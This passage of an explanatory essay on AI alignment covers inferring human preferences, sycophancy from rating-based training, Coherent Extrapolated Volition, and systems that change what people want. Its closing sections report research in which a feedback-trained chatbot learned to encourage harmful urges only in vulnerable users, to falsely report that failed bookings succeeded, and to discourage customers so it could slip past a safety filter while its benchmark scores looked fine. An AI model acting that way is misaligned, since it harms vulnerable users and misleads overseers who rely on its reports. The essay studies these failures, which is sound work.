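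The game also fixes θ at the start, and neither player can change it. A robot playing with Bob would gain nothing by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because it would still be working for his original objective. This property is attractive, but it depends on assuming that people's wants never change.

### Telling wants from mistakes

To learn from the smoker, a system has to know which of her choices express what she wants and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a system can't work this out from behaviour alone, however much of it the system observes.

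Take a commuter who could travel by bus or by train and always takes the bus. At least three accounts of her fit.

| Account of the commuter | Value of bus | Value of train | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers the bus | +1 | −1 | Picks the better option | Bus |
| Perfectly mistaken, prefers the train | −1 | +1 | Picks the worse option | Bus |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the bus regardless | Bus |

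A helpful machine would buy the rational commuter a bus pass, but it would help the perfectly mistaken one by hiding her bus pass and putting her on the train.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any planner p, they define a negative planner, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Giving −p the opposite reward function produces the original behaviour, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A commuter who wants to avoid the bus and always errs therefore behaves identically to one who wants the bus and never errs. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour, since one can posit a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

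A system can clear up some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning by watching people in more varied settings, but not this one. If a taxi service opens, the rational commuter and her mistaken double will still make the same choice. Asking them doesn't help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and the perfectly mistaken commuter would answer wrongly.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the opposite account is about as simple as the sensible one. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify that the commuter is impatient, forgetful and more upset by a loss than pleased by an equal gain. "She is always right" and "she wants nothing"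 are both shorter. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the true account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann claim it only for reasonable languages.

A mistake could do a lot of harm. An earlier theorem implies that whatever the machine does, its behaviour will be at least half as bad as the worst possible according to some reward function it can't rule out.

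A natural reply is that nobody has met the perfectly mistaken commuter, and that a modest assumption rules her out, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this kind are the way to solve the problem. They observe that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share assumptions that designers could build into a machine. Other researchers have built systems that infer a person's biases and preferences together. Such a system might detect that the smoker accepts cigarettes in the evening and the next morning pays for a course to help her quit. A wish to stop, combined with a weakness for whatever is in front of her, explains that pattern better than a fondness for smoking.

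The assumption doesn't help much with less obvious cases. A man who fasts during daylight for a month is visibly hungry but refuses food. A designer who classed religious observance as a bias would build a machine that inferred he wanted to eat, and no observation of the man would prove the designer wrong. Deciding when someone who gives up comfort or profit is making a mistake is partly a judgement about how to live, and observing the person doesn't settle it.

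What counts as manipulation also depends on assumptions about how well a person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates someone when it pushes him into situations where his behaviour serves his reward function very badly. Getting Lars drunk before asking him to upload fits that description if his sober refusals expressed what he wanted. A machine that assumed he chose equally well drunk or sober would treat his yes as new evidence of what he wanted.

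### Asking for ratings

Developers of today's chatbots rely heavily on ratings. People compare pairs of answers or press a thumbs-up button, and the developers train a second model to predict these ratings. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that score well with the second model. A rating is a stated preference, which seems to avoid guesswork, but it reflects a person's impression at the time, and people tend to respond well to flattery.

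In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly blamed a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a small trial suggested that users liked it.

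Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who dealt with a sycophantic system became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

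The experiments measured what people said they would do about a quarrel, and some who blamed the other person may have been right. But participants preferred the system that left them less inclined to make up, and a developer who trained on their ratings would strengthen that effect. As with the Outcome Pump, a slight advantage for flattery might do little harm under light training and a lot under heavy training. Such training may also change what users want, which is a separate problem from misreading what they already want.

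### Preferences as a measure and as a right

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor measure of values even when people rate carefully. A ranking omits the reasons behind it, as with the two guests who refuse ham. Some values also can't be placed on a single scale. A woman choosing between caring for her father and taking a post abroad may be unable to say that either is better. If she valued the two exactly equally, a slightly higher salary would make her choose the post. But a small raise doesn't decide it for her, because she isn't weighing two amounts of the same thing. The formula used for the music listener can represent her hesitation only as a near tie, so with a large enough β it would wrongly predict that a small raise would send her abroad.

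The proposed alternative is for AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would agree on. Doctors already work this way. A good doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just to get a higher rating from the patient. A chatbot that followed a comparable standard for advisers would tell a user that he had treated his sister badly, even if he would respond with a thumbs-down.

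This would probably have spared OpenAI its embarrassment, since the testers' unease was a better guide than the users' approval. But somebody has to write the standard and decide when it overrides what a user asks for. A company that regularly overruled its customers on the grounds that it knew what they really valued could justify almost anything, including steering them towards its own products. Agreement among the people affected would help, but an unusual person might still have to live by other people's idea of a sensible life.

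The alternative to acting on a person's preferences is usually acting on the judgement of someone else, who has often seen less of that person's life and won't have to live with the result. Preferences are therefore worth treating as evidence, even if they are weak evidence. They also deserve weight for a reason that doesn't depend on their accuracy. An election clerk counts a vote without checking that it reflects the voter's deepest values, because the decision is partly the voter's to make. If the retired man asks a machine to leave his love of trains alone, his request has a similar standing, even if the machine could show that he would be happier taking the bus. His request for the railway itself has less standing, because the track would cross other people's land.

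A machine that respects what people ask for also leaves them with their mistakes. To correct those mistakes without substituting its own judgement for theirs, it might try to work out what they would ask for if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

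## Doing what people would want on reflection

A traveller who feels ill asks for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A friend who knew would bring him water, and he would probably thank her for it. The philosopher Peter Railton used a case like this to separate what a person wants from what is good for him. A superintelligence could likewise give people what they would want if they knew more and had thought harder, even when they ask for something else.

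### Advice from a better-informed self

Richard Brandt, another philosopher, proposed a test for individual desires. A desire counts as rational if it survives after the person has gone over all the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose the fear once he had fully taken in how rarely dogs bite.

Railton's test relies on advice. A fully informed traveller would have no use for a guidebook, so a machine that copied his wants would leave the actual traveller without one. On Railton's account, roughly,

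X is good for A if and only if A⁺ would want A to want X

where A⁺ is A with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith illustrates the difference between advice and example with a squash player who has just lost badly. A calm version of him would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that if he got that close he would hit the man with his racket, so the calm version would advise him to smile and leave the court.

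Smith also expected fully rational people to agree in the end about what someone in given circumstances should do, but Railton's account doesn't require this. A machine looking after one traveller could ignore this difference between the accounts, but a machine acting for everybody would need to know how much people would still disagree when fully informed.

### Why a designer might not write the values down

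The main practical reason for relying on idealised preferences is that nobody knows how to write human values into a program. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom's judgement that coding them explicitly is "hopelessly out of reach", because a word like "happiness" would ultimately have to be defined in mathematical operations and memory addresses. Petersen adds that even an instruction to make paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper. Bostrom would give the machine a way to find out what people value, rather than a list of values, an approach he calls indirect normativity. By studying people, the machine may still find values that its designers forgot.

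In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful, literal-minded genie that will return in fifty years, ask for a moral theory and enforce it throughout the universe for ever. If the theory is that pleasure should be maximised, the genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that each relive the same blissful moment. If the theory is that suffering should be minimised, it would painlessly kill everyone. If the theory is that as many desires as possible should be satisfied, it could rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which would also stop their desires from clashing. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend idealised preferences as a more promising basis, and presumably few people would, on reflection, ask for any of these outcomes.

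### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a version for all of humanity, usually called CEV. Yudkowsky introduces it with the example of a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, and someone who just handed him box A would hardly have helped him.

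The procedure starts with a model of the mind of each person now alive, in as much detail as the prediction needs. The machine then predicts what these people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In principle, this is like giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what she believed after another fifty years of growing up. She grows up among other people because Yudkowsky wanted the prediction to include how they would change her mind. He also didn't want the machine to simulate anyone in so much detail that the simulation was itself a person, which may limit how accurate the predictions can be.

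Yudkowsky later described the central step in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post about the philosophers' theories. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. The machine has a model of him that correctly predicts he will drink it. It separates his values from his beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he will ask for water. But, as with the commuter, the machine can't tell from watching the man which parts of the model are values and which are mistakes. Yudkowsky assumes that the machine might also read people's brains. That would give it more evidence, but not a rule for telling the two apart.

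In another of Yudkowsky's cases, knowledge alone wouldn't be enough. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The machine looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

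He suggests three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. *Spread* is how much the result varies across the ways her thinking could develop. *Muddle* is how much she contradicts herself, as when she would turn down a banana if given one but complain if she weren't.

### When people's wishes conflict

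Extrapolation deals with one mind at a time. For humanity's wishes to be coherent as well, many people's extrapolated wishes must strongly agree, and others must not strongly disagree. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of wishes to count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if we multiplied each side's percentage of people by a strength between 0 and 1, the 60% with a strength of 0.1 would score 6 and the 10% with a strength of 0.9 would score 9.

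Blocking something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

He expected many conflicts to shrink under extrapolation. Two villages that accuse each other of poisoning a well might make peace once both learned that the arsenic came from the rock. He also argued that love adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't, since people on both sides of a feud may wish everyone well, while the haters on each side want opposite things. If people's wishes are still too scattered after extrapolation, the machine is supposed to stop and fail visibly rather than guess.

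The procedure answers a single question, which is what humanity would want to run in its place. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want something like emergency first aid for civilisation and would prefer to decide the rest themselves. He was still revising the proposal when he published it, and had come to doubt that his rules about coherence belonged in the starting procedure, because a rule that demands compromise is hard to remove by compromise.

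In the worst case Yudkowsky considered, people do agree, but on something bad. If 80% of humanity turned out on reflection to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. To explain why, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither he nor they would want the other's values written in, but both could accept a procedure that included everyone and extrapolated far enough to correct its own mistakes.

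This is a good argument against a designer's private list. But the designer still has to decide how far to extrapolate, in what order, and how to combine the results. Those choices can determine the outcome as much as a list would.

### Two arguments in two orders

Ines is a teacher with some money to spare. She could send it to strangers abroad who badly need it or spend it on her nieces' education, and she hasn't made up her mind. The machine tries to work out what she would choose after hearing the best argument on each side.

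One argument is that a child's life matters as much in another country as it does next door. Someone who reads this first may come to regard the pull of family as a bias, and a later defence of family loyalty will look like an excuse for that bias. The other is that a good aunt gives her own relatives a special place. If someone reads that argument first, she may come to regard loyalty as part of being good, and the case for strangers will seem cold.

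We can represent her view as a number, positive if she favours the strangers and negative if she favours the nieces. She starts at 0. Each argument moves her 4 points towards its side if she is undecided or already leans that way, but only 1 point if she leans the other way.

| What she reads first | After one argument | After both | After reading both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for strangers | +4 | +3 | +6 |
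| The case for family | −4 | −3 | −6 |

The woman's ideal depends on the order in which she reads the two arguments, even though she makes no mistake of fact. In one order her ideal is to treat all children alike, and in the other it is to look after her own. Rereading the arguments pushes the two results further apart. If she gives an unwelcome argument a fraction *d* of its full force, each round moves her another 4(1 − *d*) points towards the side she read first. The order stops mattering only at *d* = 1, when she weighs both arguments equally whatever she already thinks, and then she ends undecided, as she began.

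Discounting unwelcome arguments is often a bias, but a properly idealised Ines would not necessarily have *d* = 1. Someone who has become convinced that family loyalty is a prejudice should give less weight to an appeal to family loyalty, just as a judge gives less weight to a witness she has good reason to distrust. With a witness, other evidence can show whether the distrust was deserved. But if there is no fact about the best ideal apart from what Ines would conclude, whoever writes the reading list chooses her ideal, because nothing outside her reasoning can show which reading order misled her.

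A cautious machine could try both orders. It would find a great deal of spread, and under Yudkowsky's rules it should then leave the choice open for Ines. That is probably the right response, but it means the machine can't tell her what she would want on reflection about the question she was unsure of.

### No single place to judge from

Ines only had to read, but choosing between whole lives is harder, because some things about a life are hard to appreciate without living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's well-being by what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. One of his objections is that an advisor would need to have led both lives to compare them properly, and the first would affect how she experienced the second. Someone who has spent ten years in a busy city can't then find out what it is like to grow old in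 a valley without ever having left it. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to compare lives she no longer remembered.

The standard of comparison may also depend on which life she leads. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who, if she married, would adopt such high standards for marriage that she would judge her own a failure. If she stayed single, she would expect less of marriage and wish she had married. She would prefer the other life in either case, and there is no neutral version of her to consult.

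Yudkowsky answered several of Sobel's objections in his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A machine could model many possible lives at once, so it wouldn't have to forget one to consider another. He also thought it shouldn't simply adopt the feelings of each person it models. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, and he didn't want the machine to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. But this requires a judge outside each life that uses the original person's values and still does justice to what the life is like for the person living it. He admitted that his reply mostly moves Sobel's difficulty into building that judge.

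Sobel also worried that an advisor used to perfection might think the actual person so limited as to be better off dead. Yudkowsky's reply to this objection is stronger. People tend to feel a loss about twice as keenly as a gain of the same size, so an advisor who pictured ordinary life as a fall from her own state would find it unbearable. A machine that judged each outcome on its own, rather than as a loss from the advisor's position, would recognize that the person enjoys ordinary things such as breakfast.

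The post proposes a sort of parliament. The machine would extrapolate the person from different ages and along different paths, and some of the resulting versions would vote and trade with one another. Ines's two selves might agree to split the money. But one reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think it settles conflicts between people. A parliament also needs voting rules. If every version had an equal vote, the machine could change the result by generating more paths that begin with the case for family.

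### Who chooses the procedure

Giving the person all the facts may not let a designer pick the right procedure without consulting anyone's values. No human could hold all the facts in mind, so the advisor would have to be something vastly larger and stranger than Ines. If it recommended covering a continent with machinery whose purpose she couldn't grasp, she would have little way of telling whether it had seen something wonderful or stopped being her. And even if she knew everything about her nieces and about the strangers, she might still be torn between loyalty and fairness.

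Alternatively, she could choose the procedure herself, by the standards she has now. This keeps the result closer to her, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the money, and she might trust a method that she would reject if she knew more about it. Letting her idealised self choose the method is circular, because somebody must first decide how to idealise her. The approval of people who have been through a method is also weak evidence for it, since people who have been through a cult's retreat often say that it opened their eyes.

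Petersen has a partial answer. He notes that people seem to learn what they want most deeply, as Scrooge does when he comes to value good company over money, rather than swap goals at random. On his account, they look for the most coherent set of goals and beliefs, and no single goal is beyond question. This explains how reflection could improve someone's goals without a master goal to measure them against. It doesn't help Ines choose, though, because her two ideals may be equally coherent. Petersen also reports Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim was to make people suffer. He agrees that coherence alone may not be enough, but argues that coherence combined with a superintelligence's other beliefs might be.

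A more modest reply is that idealised selves can be useful without agreeing about everything. Both of Ines's idealised selves would want her to avoid a fraudulent charity, and neither would want her to burn the money. Similarly, the word "bald" is useful even though some cases are borderline. A machine could act where nearly every reasonable way of idealising a person gives the same result and leave the other decisions to her. She would then be making up her mind, because there would be no existing correct answer for the machine to find.

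### Whose wishes go in

CEV starts from the people alive today. Other animals count only to the extent that those people would care about them on reflection. Yudkowsky thought the first round of extrapolation could determine whether chimpanzees are included in the next.

A procedure could extrapolate the values of only men, or of only the head of the company that built the machine. The men might turn out to care a great deal about women once they had thought about it, but women would be foolish to rely on that if a procedure could include them too. Animals would be in the same position if the procedure extrapolated only humans, and people's record with them is worse. Factory farms cause enormous suffering to make food slightly cheaper or tastier. A superintelligence that shared this indifference could do far more harm, for example by settling other planets with wildlife that mostly starves,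 or by running vast numbers of simulated minds that can suffer. One proposed variant of CEV would therefore count every sentient being directly, including any future digital ones.

It is hard to say what extrapolation would mean for a hen. If the machine enlarged her mind until she could understand the question, she would no longer be much like a hen when she answered it. Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty with babies. A six-month-old has no wish to grow into an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only what it found in the baby's mind might produce a sort of giant infant. For hens and babies, it makes more sense to count interests, such as being free from pain, than imagined opinions. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give those interests, and the choice would matter a great deal for hens because there are roughly three chickens alive for every person.

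Leaving animals out at the start need not be as final as Hanna's definition of "human" in *Friendship Is Optimal*, because the people who are included could later vote to include animals. But they would have to want to, and a majority that could exclude a fifth of humanity could certainly keep excluding animals.

### When the person disagrees

Suppose the machine predicts that the retired man would prefer the bus to his railway if he knew more. It tells him so, and he says no. Yudkowsky thought that if a human friend had made the prediction, the man's answer should settle the matter once he had heard the argument. People are too bad at predicting one another, and too fond of interfering for someone's own good, to be trusted to overrule him.

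Yudkowsky set a different standard for machines. He thought that giving Fred a genie that explained why his wish would kill him, then granted it when Fred lost patience, was hardly better than shooting him. Under CEV, what Fred decides today counts for something, but a confident prediction that he would later be horrified could outweigh it. One reader objected to this power over individuals and asked why people shouldn't at least have the final say over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that it was safer to start with a collective procedure, because humanity could switch to an individual one later but couldn't switch back.

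He didn't claim that the result would have moral authority, and he felt no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He also thought the machine shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. This seems a mistake, at least when the machine is about to overrule someone. The retired man may know something about himself that the model lacks, and he can't point it out if he never hears the reasoning.

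His refusal is also evidence about the prediction. If the distance is short, an explanation will usually persuade him, and asking him takes little effort. If he has listened carefully and still refuses, the distance is longer than the machine estimated, and by Yudkowsky's own measure the prediction deserves less trust. In an emergency, it's fine to take the bleach away from the man without debating him first, but a preference for trains over buses is not an emergency.

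For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky considered a final check by a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He wasn't sure the check would be needed, and he worried that it might block a good future. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been appalled by interracial marriage, and some things about any much better future would probably appal people now. If a good future had ten surprising features, and each had a one in ten chance of making the judge reject it, the judge would approve it only about 35% of the time. After a rejection, the programmers could try a different starting point, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts in total, because anyone who kept trying until they liked the outcome would in effect be choosing it themselves.

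The judge would answer once for everybody. If the answer was yes, the retired man would have no separate veto, and his refusal would be one small part of the data the machine had used to predict what humanity wanted.

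## Changing what people want

Working out what people would want on reflection is difficult, and some people will reject the answer. A capable enough machine could avoid both problems by changing people's wants to fit what it can provide. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands ...", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, machines end up doing this because they are trying to keep people safe.

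Underhill sells household robots in a small town. A rival firm arrives, staffed by small black robots called humanoids, whose purpose is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The humanoids work for nothing, take over nearly every job in town, and stop people from doing anything that might hurt them. When somebody remains unhappy, the humanoids operate on his brain. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids after a war fought with his earlier discovery destroyed his planet. He tries to destroy their control centre and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented anything. As a humanoid drives Underhill home, Underhill hurriedly assures it that he is perfectly happy too.

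A carpenter might be miserable because the humanoids have taken his saw. They could cheer him up by giving it back, but then he might cut himself. If injury and misery both count as harm, an operation that makes him stop missing the saw prevents both. If a rule limits the risks a machine may allow in the world but not what it may do to a person's mind, changing the mind becomes the easier option. CelestAI at least had to get Lars to ask before it altered him, whereas the humanoids alter Sledge without asking him.

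If someone surveyed the town afterwards, people would rate the humanoids very highly. Sledge and Underhill would give the same answer, that they were content. Sledge would mean it because his wants have changed, but Underhill's have not, and he would say it out of fear.

### Wants that shrink to fit

People's wants can also change without surgery. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to illustrate what he called adaptive preferences, wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person believes are open. Without learning anything new about the grapes, the fox stops wanting them because he can't reach them, and he doesn't realise that this is the reason. Elster contrasted this with deliberately changing one's own tastes, as a man might if his doctor forbade him wine and he set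 out to become fond of tea.

Elster argued against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm. The retired man's neighbour may be like the fox. She wanted the railway back for a few years after it shut, but now she says the trains were always late. A machine that satisfied her present wants would leave the line closed, and one that planned further ahead might keep it closed until the retired man agreed with her.

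The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after famine struck Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they complained less because they had come to expect so little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, an Indian woman who had carried bricks at a kiln for decades. She earned less than the men and couldn't be promoted as they could, but she didn't seem to think this was unjust.

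Contentment can therefore be a sign of deprivation, but only when there is other evidence about how someone lives. Women in excellent health could have given the same answers as the widows. Adapting also isn't always a loss. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love rowing has fitted her wants to her options, and telling her that she doesn't really like rowing would be insulting and probably wrong.

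One rough test is to give people back the option and see what they do. If the fox gets a ladder and eats the grapes, he never disliked them much. But a machine that controls people's options can prevent the test. If it is scored on how few people complain, it has no reason to allow the test, because a woman who has stopped complaining improves its score as much as one who has nothing to complain about.

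### A model in which wants can move

Bob, the man whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, is an example from a general model that Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the system chooses an action, and the two together determine how likely each possible next state is. A fixed reward function scores what happens. In the extended version, the person whose wants supply the scores can change too:

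M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind can be in, and θ is one of these conditions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The last part, T, describes how things change:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

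This is the probability of the next state and the next condition of the person's mind, given the present ones and the system's action. The action can therefore change what the person wants as well as her surroundings. In the assistance game, by contrast, θ stayed fixed whatever the robot did.

A common objective is to add up the scores a person gives at each step, in whatever condition she is in at the time:

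Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. If it nudges her, she is energised at the next step; otherwise she is tired. Her scores depend on whether she is tired or energised.

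| Diana's condition | Score if the trainer nudges her | Score if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | −100 | +10 |
| Energised | +100 | −100 |

Diana starts out tired. If the trainer does nothing for three steps, she gives each step a score of 10, for a total of 30. If it nudges her at every step, she gives the first nudge −100 and each of the next two +100, for a total of 100. Over H steps, constant nudging scores 100(H − 2) and doing nothing scores 10H, so nudging scores higher whenever there are three or more steps. Diana would never have agreed to this plan while tired, but only the first score comes from her tired self, and the rest come from her after the trainer has changed her.

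Carroll and colleagues point out that the model of Bob and his news feed is mathematically identical to the model of Diana and her trainer. Replacing "nudge" with "show him conspiracy theories" changes none of the numbers. Many people would be pleased with the trainer, since exercise is good for Diana. But a designer who thinks the trainer is doing well and the news feed is doing badly must be relying on something outside the numbers. Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices of whose scores should count and found problems with all of them.

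If tired Diana scored being nudged at −1,000 instead of −100, constant nudging would still win from the thirteenth step. This weakens one defence of adding up the scores, which is that she would have given nudging a much lower score if she really hated it. She could keep constant nudging from winning by making her objection grow with the horizon, but energised Diana could then raise her own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to Diana in both conditions, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare a person's earlier and later selves in this way.

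People's wants also change without machines. Bob might have drifted into conspiracy theories through a friend at work. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the conditions she passes through, compared with a policy of doing nothing. A score gives the system an incentive to influence her if every policy that maximises the score does so. This comparison works well for a trainer that can keep quiet, but a news feed has to show something. Its designer has to decide which feed counts as doing nothing, and that choice affects the measured influence.

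### How far ahead the system plans

If Diana's trainer plans only one or two steps ahead, the best plan is to leave her alone. Building systems that don't plan far ahead can sometimes prevent unwanted influence, because some kinds of influence take time. If it takes ten conversations to talk someone out of becoming a nurse, a system that learns only from the results of single conversations can't learn to do it.

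A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for any score it loses at first by influencing a person. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which a person can be in one of two conditions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average score without it, the system has an incentive to cause the change once the horizon is long enough. Diana can become tired again, so the theorem doesn't cover her, but the same reasoning applies. Her long-run average is 100 with constant nudging and 10 without it, so over a long enough horizon the system scores higher by nudging her, even if the first nudge is very unpleasant.

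But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Another of their examples is clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes readers lose trust in the site. Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest headline 5 units of attention and clickbait 8, but after seeing clickbait she gives any headline only 1. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while three honest headlines earn 15. A system that plans three steps ahead would run two honest headlines and then clickbait, for a total of 18, because it doesn't count the effects of lost trust after the third step. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

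A short horizon also gives no protection if the person scores the system's action only after it has changed her. If the trainer nudges Diana once and asks her about it when she is energised, she scores the nudge at 100. If it leaves her alone and asks her while she is still tired, she scores that choice at 10. Nudging is then worthwhile even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings resembles this case, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

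### Beliefs, behaviour and wants

In Carroll and colleagues' model, θ can include a person's beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences, so a change in θ isn't necessarily a change in what she wants. Diana's energy, for example, might change her mood for an afternoon without altering anything she cares about.

Suppose a woman named Marta talks to a chatbot for a month and stops eating meat. The chatbot may have changed her beliefs by convincing her that meat would make her ill. It may have changed only her behaviour, if she follows the menus it writes because they save her time. Or she may have come to care about animals and no longer want to eat them. Her shopping receipts wouldn't show which explanation is right, but the explanations differ in what would lead her to eat meat again. If she stopped only because she thought meat would make her ill, she would start again once a doctor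 corrected her. If she was only following the menus, she would probably drift back after the chatbot shut down. If she had come to care about animals, neither event would give her a reason to change her diet.

The persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to a charity and opinions about policy. An opinion about policy combines a belief about what the policy would do with a view about what matters, so a change of a few points on a scale doesn't show which one changed.

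### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to influence users in harmful ways from ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work, these models rated each reply on a ten-point scale from the user's point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

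The conversations covered four kinds of use. Some users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. A third group asked about politics. The fourth wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the drug users, agreeing with extreme political views and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% while behaving properly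 with everyone else.

This selectiveness earned higher ratings than treating all users alike. Among 1,000 users, a chatbot that encouraged everyone's worst urges would please 20 and displease 980. One that gave everyone good advice would please the 980 but miss the extra approval it could get from the other 20. In the main version of the experiment, users' descriptions hinted that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, which made them easier to identify. But Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without these hints.

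Tests that average over many users can easily miss such behaviour. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy conversations. But it improved the chatbot's test results, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

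The booking example comes closest to the choice between changing the world and changing the person. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage customers from travelling. It might ask a customer whether he was sure he wanted to go to New York in such weather. It couldn't get him the ticket, so it tried to weaken his wish to travel. No one had programmed it to do this, but the tactic avoided a bad rating and was subtle enough to get past the filter.

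A good travel agent might ask the same question about the weather. The question is objectionable here because the chatbot learned to ask it when the tool failed, and the customer, who didn't know about the failure, would reasonably take it as advice about New York.

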